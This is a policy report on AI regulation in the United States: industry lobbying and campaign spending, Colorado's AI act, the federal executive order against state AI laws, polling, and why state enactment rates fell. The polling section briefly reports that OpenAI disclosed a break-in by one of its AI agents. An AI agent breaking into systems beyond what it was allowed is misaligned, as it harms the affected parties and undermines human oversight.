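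Most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed lost in November, including the PACs' biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which was not a neutral observer, called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of the losing side's money was probably crypto's, so those losses are weaker evidence about AI money than they seem. Crypto groups spent $58.6 million on three losses alone.

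The money may still have an effect despite the losses in close races. The largest AI network spent mainly in safe seats, and the winners there will vote on AI bills in the next Congress. They may be grateful for the support, or they may think they would have won without it.

Companies have also put money into state elections. Meta set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

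AI companies disagree about regulation, and some of their money supports candidates who want more of it, through Public First. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### A test case: Colorado's AI act

Colorado is a good place to look for the effects of lobbying because legislators took up the same AI law several times in two years. CAID reports that legislators significantly narrowed the 2024 act under pressure from the technology industry before passing it. Companies then spent two years lobbying against the remaining duties, especially risk assessments and rules on algorithmic discrimination. Governor Polis also wanted changes and said so when he signed the act.

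In the August 2025 special session, legislators delayed the act until June 2026. CAID also calls that session's law a new transparency act, but the dates it gives, like Stanford HAI's, indicate a delay. In October, Polis convened a work group that included large technology companies, venture capitalists and consumer groups. Its unanimous draft became the basis for the 2026 law.

| Request or proposal | August 2025 session | 2026 law |
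|---|---|---|
| Technology companies: no risk assessments or discrimination duties | Delayed | Dropped |
| Governor: simpler compliance | Delay only | Largely granted |
| Work group: notices, corrections and human review | – | Included |
| Work group: 90 days to fix a violation | – | 60 days, until 2030 |

The companies got most of what they wanted. They gained time in the special session, and legislators dropped the main duties nine months later. But the new law gives individuals rights to notice and correction, and legislators shortened the grace period in the work group's draft.

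Lobbying probably contributed to this result, but the case can't show how much. The governor and the companies wanted similar changes, and his objections may have come from their lobbying, his own views, or both. xAI's lawsuit against the old law may also have mattered. Consumer groups in the work group accepted the draft too, but the unanimous vote doesn't show whether they thought rights for individuals were worth more than impact assessments or feared that the alternative was another delay.

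Sources also disagree about what happened earlier in 2025. CAID says that SB 25-318 would have extended the act's protections and died under industry pressure. Stanford HAI says that the 2025 amendments would have narrowed the law. If so, a partial concession to companies failed, perhaps because they were holding out for more. The bill's text and the lobbyists' recorded positions would settle the question.

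Colorado bills can also fail even when they have no powerful opponents. According to CAID, three proposals to use AI to detect or fight wildfires had strong public support but failed in the appropriations process because they cost money.

### Capture, expertise or good timing?

Tanglis and O'Grady argue that corporate lobbying "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". This is the capture explanation, in which companies use money and access to get the rules they want. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Even from 2020 to 2022, when there were only about 1,300 AI lobbyists, Congress passed no general rules for AI companies. By 2024 the number of lobbyists had more than doubled, yet AI bills became law about as often as other federal bills.

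Capture explains what bills contain more convincingly than it explains how many pass. Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a law that drops most of the preventive duties, but both laws would count as successes in an enactment rate. Companies also seem better at stopping or weakening rules than at getting their own passed. Preempting state AI rules was a dominant lobbying subject in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), but Congress rejected preemption twice that year.

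Legislators may also change bills because lobbyists tell them something true. The objection to SB 1047's shutdown rule, that a developer can't switch off downloaded copies of a model, was correct, but it also suited companies that wanted a weaker bill. The scope of an amendment can suggest whether legislators were only fixing that problem, since exempting downloaded copies would be enough and deleting the whole shutdown duty would go much further. It would also help to know whether engineers with no stake in the companies made the same objection.

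The third explanation is that lobbyists focus on bills that could pass. Few companies will pay to fight a bill that will never get a hearing. Suppose legislators introduce 100 AI bills and only 20 have a real chance of passing. Companies lobby against those 20 and stop four that would have passed, leaving ten that become law. Half of the lobbied bills pass, and none of the other 80 do. A simple comparison of those rates would suggest that lobbying helps bills pass, even though all the lobbying in this example was against them.

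The dates when companies register positions on bills could help separate these explanations. If companies register only after bills clear their first committee, they are probably following bills that were already moving. If they register opposition earlier, and similar unopposed bills get further, lobbying is a more likely cause of the difference. Colorado's disclosures of positions would make this test possible for at least one state.

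Another test would track one clause across states. New York dropped outside audits from its frontier bill while Illinois kept them, though both laws apply to largely the same companies. Comparing what those companies asked for in each state, and when, would show whether they lobbied harder in New York or found legislators there easier to persuade.

An earlier study cited by Slobozhan and colleagues found that lobbying was associated with bills' outcomes, but less strongly when the public was paying attention. If that holds for AI bills, lobbyists should have more influence over a definition in a procurement bill than over a ban on chatbots that encourage self-harm.

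## Has federal pressure slowed the states?

States with legislative sessions in both years seem to have enacted about as many AI laws in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. That was despite an executive order against state AI laws, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 after Congress had twice declined to block such laws. But fewer states enacted an AI law, and the order may be one reason. Although federal agencies have carried out little of it, its threats could still discourage legislators.

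### What the order requires

An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't cancel a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits, money and new federal rules. As LawAI explains, the order directs the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states. It suggests arguing that a state law interferes with commerce between states or that existing federal regulations already override it, but the task force can use any other legal argument.

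The order also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that the list should focus on laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or that force companies to disclose information in ways that may violate the First Amendment. The first category targets rules against algorithmic discrimination. For example, a state law might require a lender to correct for a model that gives one group of applicants lower scores. Supporters would say the law removes a bias, while the administration might say it makes the model less truthful.

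States on the list would lose their "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42 billion federal fund for extending internet access. These funds are the part left over after a state has paid for new networks. The order makes listed states ineligible for them "to the maximum extent allowed" by federal law, according to POTs and PANs' *BEAD Non-deployment Complications*. Experts quickly questioned whether the government could legally attach that condition, though states weren't certain to sue over it (Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025)).

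The order exempts some subjects, including child safety and "AI compute and data center infrastructure", according to Brennen. Formally, the exemptions apply to the federal law that the order asks officials to draft, not to the lawsuits or the funding condition. But the White House also said it wouldn't target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

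### What have the agencies done?

Only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to a June commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation, or WLF (2026).

| Step | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | Created 9 January 2026 |
| Commerce list of onerous laws | Unpublished in late June |
| BEAD funding notice | Unpublished in late September |
| Federal Trade Commission statement on when consumer protection law overrides state AI laws | Unpublished in late June |
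| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard | Waiting for the Commerce list in late June |

The Justice Department has apparently challenged only one state AI law in court, Colorado's 2024 act, by joining a lawsuit that the AI company xAI had already filed. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

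Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day, 24 April. WLF reports that the court "fully blocked enforcement" three days later and calls this the task force's first win. But Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on an injunction, so the court seems to have accepted a pause without deciding that the act was unconstitutional. Legislators replaced the act in May.

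It isn't clear that the task force was responsible for the Justice Department joining xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law. The department didn't respond when asked, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a process in which the Commerce Department first refers a law to the task force, which then has to sue and persuade a court to block it. The Commerce Department had published no list of such laws when the Justice Department joined the case. In June, ABC News reported no sign that the White House had carried out its threat to challenge a state's AI law in court, which is true only if joining xAI's case doesn't count.

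xAI has since sued Minnesota as well, over a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists this as a private challenge. The court refused to block the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its passage to sue. The judge didn't discuss whether the law was likely to be constitutional, and xAI appealed.

### Has any state lost broadband money?

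No state seems to have lost BEAD money because of an AI law, but all states have been waiting for permission to spend their non-deployment funds, which total up to $21 billion. According to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026), the Commerce Department had planned to issue spending guidance in March, together with the notice on AI laws, but it released neither and then missed later target dates for the guidance.

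In September, federal officials said they would use some of the non-deployment money for homes and businesses that still lacked service (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States received lists of eligible locations in November. The longer this process continues, the less of the money may be left to threaten states with.

States with strict AI laws have still received approval for their main BEAD grants. Illinois enacted its audit requirement for frontier developers in July, and federal officials approved its BEAD plan in August (Quinlan, 2026, *All states and territories secure approvals from NTIA on BEAD final proposals*). California, which has the most AI laws by Stanford HAI's count, accepted $1.4 billion in November. It objected to some federal conditions, but those concerned net neutrality and telephone companies' duty to serve all customers (Neenan,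 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). The order never threatened the main grants, so these approvals don't show that the non-deployment money is safe.

### Did states enact fewer laws?

Brennen's count for New York University (NYU) fell from 121 AI laws by 1 July 2025 to 109 a year later. But Texas and three other states had no regular session in 2026, so a fair comparison should exclude them from both years.

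NYU doesn't break down its total by state, but subtracting the 12 Texas laws in Stanford HAI's count leaves at most 109 laws for the 46 remaining states in 2025, no more than in 2026. NYU may have counted fewer laws in Texas, but the 46 states would show a decline only if the four absent states together contributed fewer than 12 laws to NYU's 2025 total.

| NYU count by 1 July | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
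| AI laws, all states | 121 | 109 |
| AI laws, excluding the four states | probably 109 or fewer | 109 |
| Enacting states | 39 | 29 |
| Enacting states, excluding the four | 35 to 38 | 29 |

The calendar explains less of the fall in the number of states enacting AI laws. Even if all four absent states had enacted one by July 2025, the number among the other states would still have dropped by six. About seven legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions by 1 July without enacting an AI law, while only four states enacted none in all of 2025. Some governors may have signed bills after 1 July, and California has since enacted several, but the final number of states will probably still be lower than in 2025.

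That could be a sign of federal pressure or of shorter sessions, since several states limit their even-year agenda mainly to the budget. The number of states that enacted AI laws in 2024, the last even year, would help settle this, but NYU's figures don't include it.

The number of laws in 2024 can be estimated from two other trackers. NYU's total for 2025 was 10% higher than MultiState's and 6% higher than Stanford HAI's, and raising their 2024 totals by the same percentages gives 109 and 139 laws. If the second half of 2026 produces as many laws as the second half of 2025, NYU's total for 2026 will be 147, or 6% to 35% more than the 2024 estimates. This doesn't rule out an effect from the order, because the total might have grown even faster without it.

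Legislators also seem to have introduced more bills in 2026, so the enactment rate would fall if the number of laws held steady. But by MultiState's counts, the rate had already fallen between 2024 and 2025, before the order.

### Did Republican states or those with more to lose hold back?

Brennen found that Republican states were only slightly less likely than Democratic ones to have enacted AI laws. The gap should have been larger if the order worked through party loyalty. By 1 July, 14 of the 23 states under full Republican control (61%) had enacted an AI law, compared with 11 of the 16 under full Democratic control (69%). Three of the Republican states, Texas, Montana and North Dakota, had no regular session. Excluding them raises the Republican share to 14 of 20 (70%), about the same as the Democratic share.

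Only four of the 11 states with divided control had enacted an AI law. Divided control makes most laws harder to pass, so this low share isn't good evidence that federal pressure slowed these states.

Brennen also checked whether states with more broadband money at stake held back from passing AI laws. On 1 July, states with a new AI law had an average of $742 million in broadband (BEAD) funding, and states without one had $921 million. California was still among the states without one. Brennen calculated that counting it among the states with new AI laws would change the averages to $874 million for states with a law and $780 million for states without.

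Those last two figures seem to be the wrong way round. As printed, one implies that California's BEAD allocation is $4.7 billion and the other implies $3.7 billion. If they are swapped, both imply about $1.86 billion. With that correction, states without a new AI law still had more money on average, but by $94 million instead of $179 million.

Much of the remaining gap comes from Texas, which has the largest BEAD allocation of any state, about $3.3 billion. Excluding the four states without a regular session, based on their original federal allocations, lowers the average for states without AI laws to about $810 million, only 4% more than the average for states with them. Brennen's conclusion that BEAD funding doesn't clearly separate the two groups therefore holds despite the apparent error. A better test would use only each state's non-deployment funds, the only money the order puts at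 risk.

### Did the order change what states passed?

Brennen thinks the order may have changed the content of state laws more than their number, by steering legislators towards subjects it exempts. Chatbot laws fit this idea best. By Brennen's count, only California and New York enacted companion chatbot laws in 2025, but 14 states had enacted similar laws by July 2026, eight of them under full Republican control. Republican legislators could regulate AI for child safety without opposing Trump.

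However, chatbot laws would probably have spread anyway. Most of the new ones build on the California and New York laws, which predate the order, and Brennen's centre had predicted that chatbots would be the busiest subject of 2026. States may also have been copying their neighbours, as UC Davis found in its preliminary results for earlier years.

The evidence that federal pressure steered states is weaker for data centres. States had enacted 28 data centre laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 27 a year earlier. For years these laws had mostly granted tax breaks, but many of the new ones impose restrictions. Oklahoma requires electricity companies to create rates that make large users such as data centres cover their own costs, and Idaho limits where data centres can buy water for cooling. Dozens of cities have also paused construction, which suggests that local concerns are driving much of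 the shift towards restrictions.

The order might also have pushed states away from the laws it criticises. Broad protections against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared in 2026, but such bills were already failing in 2025, before the order. Colorado's replacement for its 2024 act was public before xAI sued, so the federal intervention can't have started the rewrite. It may have helped the bill pass quickly.

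Federal pressure did not stop Illinois from passing a frontier AI law. The Trump administration opposes this kind of state regulation, but the bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. Its sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the federal threat, telling the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent".

### What would show a chilling effect?

The most direct evidence would be a sponsor who withdrew or weakened a bill and gave the order as the reason. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) comes closest. It reports that the White House was calling legislators in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked. A call like that could stop a bill without a lawsuit or a funding cut, and a count of laws wouldn't show why the bill failed. In Florida, the Republican House speaker preferred to leave AI to federal regulators, and the governor's AI bills stalled.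 But the speaker may have held that view before the order.

Bills that carried over from 2025 to 2026 would allow a more systematic test, because their sponsors wrote them before the order. Researchers could check whether committees removed disclosure or discrimination rules from these bills more often after 11 December than before, and whether they left child safety rules alone. They would also need to compare the changes with those in an earlier two-year session, since legislators often weaken bills as they advance.

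If the Commerce Department publishes its list, researchers could compare the listed states with unlisted states that have similar laws. A drop in new AI bills in only the listed states would be much stronger evidence that federal pressure slowed legislation than a change in the national total would be.

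## Why has rising public concern not raised the enactment rate?

Americans have become more worried about AI since early 2025, and state legislators have introduced and enacted more AI bills. But the number of bills has grown faster than the number of laws, so the enactment rate has fallen. Public concern doesn't necessarily help a particular bill pass, partly because legislators who agree that AI needs rules often disagree about which ones. Voters also rank AI well below the cost of living.

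### How much has concern risen?

Quinnipiac University has asked Americans some questions more than once. The figures for April 2025 and March 2026 come from Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) and Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete*. The September figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

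| Share who expect or fear that | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% | – |
| AI will make their own jobs obsolete | 21% | 30% | – |

Concern about AI in daily life had stopped rising by September 2026, even though OpenAI had disclosed the break-in by one of its agents two months earlier. A question about daily life may not capture worries about such events. In the same September poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

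Other pollsters also found rising concern. In a Gallup poll, 27% of workers said they worried about technology making their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Gallup's question covered all technology, not just AI. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found growing concern about AI's environmental impact in both parties (PBS News, 2026, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). In another AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

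Most of the increase in concern in Quinnipiac's polls came too late to explain the enactment rate for 2025, because many legislatures were already finishing their sessions that spring. An earlier shift among local officials fits the growth in bills better. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The number of state AI bills more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, by MultiState's count. These officials served in counties, cities and towns rather than state legislatures, so the survey is only indirect evidence of why state legislators introduced more bills.

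### Do voters treat AI as a priority?

Most Americans want AI regulation. In September 2026, 86% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% disagreed. Support was already strong in 2024, when 58% told Pew that the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI and 21% said it had gone too far (Bevan, 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*).

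The priority voters give AI depends on how pollsters ask. In October 2026, AP-NORC gave registered voters a list of possible priorities for the next Congress. About 40% rated new AI laws a high priority, compared with about 80% for lowering the cost of living and 70% for ending the war with Iran (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

In July, Pew Research Center asked voters to name the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. Pew's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) reports that 29% named an economic issue, while AI fell below the 4% needed to appear in the published chart. So voters may support AI laws when a pollster mentions them but rarely think of AI first.

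Congressional staff seem to know this. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. A member who lets an AI bill die therefore has little reason to expect voters to punish them.

Voters also don't see either party as the obvious choice on AI. Pew found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The next highest figure in the survey was 33%, for the budget deficit. Either party could gain support by acting, but for now a voter who wants stricter AI laws has no clear party to vote for.

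These polls mostly concern Congress. Similar polls about state elections would be more useful for explaining what happens to state bills.

### How can laws multiply while the rate falls?

MultiState's year-end review gives both bills and laws for two years, so the figures can be compared directly.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 634 | 1,208 | 1.91 |
| Bills enacted | 99 | 144 | 1.45 |
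| Enactment rate | 15.6% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

The last figure in the table is the growth in laws divided by the growth in bills:

**1.45 ÷ 1.91 = 0.76**

The 2025 enactment rate was about three-quarters of the 2024 rate, even though 45 more bills became law. Legislators enacted about one extra law for every 13 extra bills. At the 2024 rate, those extra bills would have produced about 90 more laws, twice the actual increase.

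Public concern could work in the same way, producing more laws without improving the average bill's chances. Suppose worried voters lead legislators in one state to introduce 20 AI bills instead of 10, and three become law instead of two. The state enacts 50% more AI laws, but its enactment rate falls from 20% to 15%.

Carryover bills may exaggerate the fall in the national enactment rate, because some of the 99 laws from 2024 were introduced as bills in 2023. If about 23 of them were, bills introduced in 2024 and 2025 became law within their first year at the same rate. MultiState found fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, so 23 of them becoming law in 2024 would be a lot, but not impossible.

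The enactment rate probably didn't recover in 2026, when the number of bills seems to have grown again but the number of laws in the first half of the year didn't grow. AI bills in 2025 still seem to have passed at least as often as other state bills, so the lower rate may only mean that AI bills have become more like ordinary ones.

### Why does attention build up before laws pass?

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers one explanation of why an issue can attract attention for years before legislators act on it. It describes three largely separate "streams", in which people recognise a problem, specialists develop solutions, and political conditions change, for example through an election. A major law becomes likely when the three come together in a "policy window", which may soon close.

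Chatbot laws fit this theory well. Reports of harm to children provided the problem, California and New York provided a model law in 2025, and legislators in both parties wanted to protect children. The laws then spread quickly in 2026.

Congress still lacks one of the streams needed to pass general AI rules, an agreed solution, mainly because members disagree about preemption. The OpenAI incident made the problem more visible but did not resolve that disagreement. More public concern would not resolve it either, although it might make members more willing to compromise.

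Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner explain bursts of lawmaking differently in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). Legislators can follow only a few issues at once, so they ignore many warning signs, then react strongly when an issue gets their attention. Legislative rules add friction, because each vote or committee gives opponents another chance to stop a change. Most of this friction comes after a bill is introduced, so the number of bills should respond to public concern sooner than the number of laws, as MultiState's figures suggest.

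Neither theory fits the national total of state AI laws especially well. Stanford HAI's count grew over several years, without a long period of inaction followed by a single burst. Both theories seem more useful for individual subjects, such as chatbots, and for Congress. They are also hard to disprove, because once a law has passed, it's easy to say a window was open. A better test would be to list, before the 2027 sessions, the subjects that have an agreed solution and support in both parties, then see whether bills on those subjects pass more often.

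### Do legislatures run out of time?

The number of AI laws rose by 45% in 2025. If time were the main limit, that number should have stayed about the same as bills multiplied. Suppose a state's technology committee can hear 20 bills a year, and ten of those become law. The enactment rate would be 25% if legislators introduced 40 AI bills and 12.5% if they introduced 80, but ten would become law in either case.

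Floor time isn't an obvious limit either. The 45 additional laws in 2025 averaged less than one per state, and many legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year on other subjects. California's legislature sent the governor 1,160 bills in 2026, and only a few dozen of them concerned AI.

A lack of time in specialist committees may limit enactment more, especially in short sessions. Khan and colleagues found that committee referral was the main barrier to a floor vote, though they didn't measure how busy the committees were. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the share of AI bills that got a hearing fell most in the committees that received the most bills. Legislators may also lack the knowledge to decide quickly. In Hatz and colleagues' survey of local officials, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed.

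### Do sponsors expect their bills to pass?

Some legislators may introduce AI bills mainly to show voters where they stand. The political scientist David Mayhew called this "position taking" in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). A sponsor can get press coverage for a bill and tell voters about it even if no committee hears it. Rising public concern makes such bills more attractive to introduce without helping them pass.

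Bills with no real chance of passing could explain the fall in the enactment rate. If serious AI bills had kept passing at the 2024 rate of 15.6%, about 920 of them would have produced the 144 laws of 2025. The other 286 or so bills, about 24% of the total, would then be the ones with no real chance.

Some of those bills could be duplicates rather than symbolic gestures, since several sponsors may each want to pass their own version of a popular proposal.

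Sponsors' motives are also hard to judge from the outcome. Most of the high-risk AI bills of 2025 never moved past introduction. Their sponsors may have expected little, or they may have been introducing early drafts of later laws. Jacobson and colleagues left failed bills out of their case studies partly because some are symbolic and others are unfinished proposals that may succeed in a later session. A sponsor who asks for a hearing, recruits co-sponsors and negotiates amendments is probably serious, but no tracker seems to record all of those steps.

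### Does organised opposition outweigh public support?

Most people who support AI regulation have little reason to follow a particular bill, while a company that would have to comply with it has good reason to hire a lobbyist. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups with a lot at stake often organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. AI bills fit this pattern, since 86% of Americans support safety standards but businesses do most of the AI lobbying in Washington.

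If this explanation is right, bills that impose duties on companies should pass less often than bills with few organised opponents. The rough estimates fit this prediction, since deepfake bills seem to pass far more often than bills that would regulate companies. But rules for companies are also more complicated, so legislators may reject some of them for reasons unrelated to lobbying.

Organised businesses sometimes support regulation. Idaho passed a law in 2019 requiring public access to information about the software that courts use to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Jacobson and colleagues found that a trade group for bail insurers had a central role in drafting and promoting the law. Bail insurers earn money when defendants need bail, so the software threatened their business. Civil rights advocates also had an interest in restricting the software, but for very different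 reasons.

Opposition to rules for companies was probably strong in both 2024 and 2025. It can help explain why bills containing such rules have a low success rate, but it explains the fall in the overall rate only if it grew or if bills that companies opposed became a larger share of those introduced.

### Do legislators agree on what to do?

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues surveyed all 7,355 state legislators by email, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all legislators.

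| Statement or proposal | Legislators who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI needs careful management | 96% |
| It is better to start regulating now than to wait | 65% |
| Support for privacy legislation | 64% |
| Support for making companies assess the risks of certain AI products | 45% |

Nearly every legislator said AI needs careful management, but fewer than half supported requiring risk assessments. Privacy legislation was the only proposal with more support. A bill to require risk assessments could therefore fail even in a legislature where almost everyone supports the general aim.

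Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about how to address AI's risks than about whether those risks were a major concern. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, who more often favoured lighter oversight. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few responses. The larger survey by Hatz and colleagues found the same pattern among local officials, whose party affected their views on policy more than their expectations of what AI would do.

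Voters also disagree about how to regulate AI. In a Fox News poll, about 80% favoured a careful approach to developing AI, but there was little agreement on who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until experts could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them only to slow down. A legislator could count both groups as supporters of regulation, but the groups might not support the same bill.

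Independent checking of AI systems shows how a popular idea can lead to very different laws. According to a poll by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, 67% of Americans have a positive impression of independent verification organisations, licensed expert bodies that would assess AI systems. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare the resulting state laws:

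- Illinois requires yearly audits of large frontier developers.
- California will officially designate qualified organisations but doesn't require companies to use them.
- Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five organisations.
- Virginia will only study the idea.

Legislators who disagree over remedies may still pass a weaker law, which raises the enactment rate as much as a strong one would. If they can't compromise, several versions of the same idea may all fail, which lowers the rate.

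### Has AI become a partisan issue?

Jacobson and colleagues also studied when AI divides the parties, using the testimony, debates and votes behind state AI regulation from 2019 to 2022. They grouped the laws into four cases, treating the two Illinois laws as one.

| Law | Main issue | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: pretrial risk software | Transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of job interviews | Notice and consent | Bipartisan |
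| Illinois, 2021: amendment on AI in hiring | Reporting applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance | Racial discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Use by police and schools | Some Republicans in favour |

The study identifies four things that can trigger party conflict: how sponsors define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who testifies, and the bill's policy area. Idaho's bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that bias was a problem, so the sponsor dropped the requirement and focused on transparency. The bill then passed unanimously.

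Colorado's insurance bill split interest groups in a more familiar way, with insurers and chambers of commerce opposed and civil rights and consumer groups in favor. No academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for it. Academic testimony may have helped, but the facial recognition bill also restricted government rather than private business, which alone could explain the Republican votes.

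Sponsors can try to avoid conflict by placing an AI bill in a less divisive policy area, a tactic the study calls "subsystem shopping". Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so legislators didn't treat it purely as a criminal justice bill.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that such opportunities shrank as lobbying became better organised and sponsors proposed stricter rules. However, voting became more partisan in Illinois between 2019 and 2021 but less partisan in Colorado between 2021 and 2022, so the cases don't show a steady increase in partisanship. All the bills in the study became law, so it can't show how often party conflict stops an AI bill from becoming law.

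Bipartisan sponsorship has changed little in more recent data. Brennen found that 32% of the AI laws enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties, compared with 31% of those enacted by 1 July 2026. Counting only primary sponsors, the share fell from 11% to 7%, or from roughly 17 laws to eight. With so few laws, that drop could easily be chance. Brennen also found that the parties were increasingly passing laws on the same subjects, such as chatbots.

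These figures leave out bills that failed. If partisan AI bills became more common but nearly all of them failed, the bipartisan share of enacted laws could stay the same. Comparing the sponsors of enacted and failed bills would show whether this happened.

Polls are mixed on how much AI divides voters by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found much less polarisation on AI than on issues such as immigration and inflation. But 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Voters in both parties may worry about AI, but to different degrees.

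Partisanship also doesn't have to stop a state bill. In 39 states, the same party controls both chambers and the governorship and can pass a bill without the other party's votes, as Colorado Democrats did in 2021. Party conflict is a much greater obstacle in Congress because of the Senate's 60-vote rule.

### Which explanations have the best support?

The evidence is strongest for disagreement over remedies and weakest for growing partisanship.

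| Rank | Explanation | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disagreement over remedies | Two surveys of officials and repeated disputes over specific bills | The surveys date from 2021–2023 |
| 2 | Organised opposition | Bills that regulate companies seem to pass less often | Those bills are also more complicated |
| 3 | Bills introduced to take a position | Bills grew about twice as fast as laws | Sponsors' motives are mostly hidden |
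| 4 | Limited time | Short sessions and committee bottlenecks | The number of laws still rose |
| 5 | Growing partisanship | Party conflict over some laws on discrimination | The share of laws with bipartisan sponsors barely changed |

This ranking covers only why public support doesn't lead to more state bills becoming law. Extra bills that were duplicates or had little chance of passing would explain the fall in the enactment rate between 2024 and 2025 more directly than a disagreement that existed in both years. For Congress, limited time and partisanship would both rank higher.

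## How long did statutes take to follow earlier technologies?

Congress passed its first broad law on railways 57 years after the country's first passenger line opened, but it passed its first law on atomic energy 11 years before the first full-scale commercial nuclear plant opened. These gaps vary too widely to provide a standard for judging whether AI legislation is late. State laws are a closer comparison, because states enact most AI laws. Laws against sexual deepfakes have spread among the states about as fast as data-breach laws did in the 2000s, but no other state has adopted a law like Colorado's broad AI act of 2024.

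### Seven technologies

In this table, a broad federal statute is one that sets binding rules for most of an industry or most uses of a technology.

| Technology | First commercial use in the US | First binding US statute | Broad federal statutes | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1830 | State rate laws, about 1870 | 1887 | Supreme Court ruling against state regulation |
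| Drugs | No clear date | Import inspections, 1848 | 1906, 1938, 1962 | Press exposés (1906), a mass poisoning (1938), thalidomide (1962) |
| Cars | 1896 | State speed limit, 1901 | 1966 | Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* and Senate hearings |
| Radio | 1899 | Wireless Ship Act, 1910 | 1912, 1927 | Sinking of the Titanic (1912), a court ruling that left the airwaves in chaos (1927) |
| Aviation | 1914 | Connecticut licensing law, 1911 | 1926 | No single event |
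| Nuclear energy | 1957 | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 1946 | Atomic bombings of Japan |
| Internet | About 1989 | Computer crime law, 1986 | 1996, 1998 | Alarm about online pornography |

The table gives the internet an end date only by using a loose definition of "broad". The Telecommunications Act of 1996 dealt mostly with competition among telephone and cable companies, and the two main acts of 1998 covered copyright and children's data. None of them is a general law on internet companies, so the internet would have no end date under a stricter definition.

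### Which year starts the clock?

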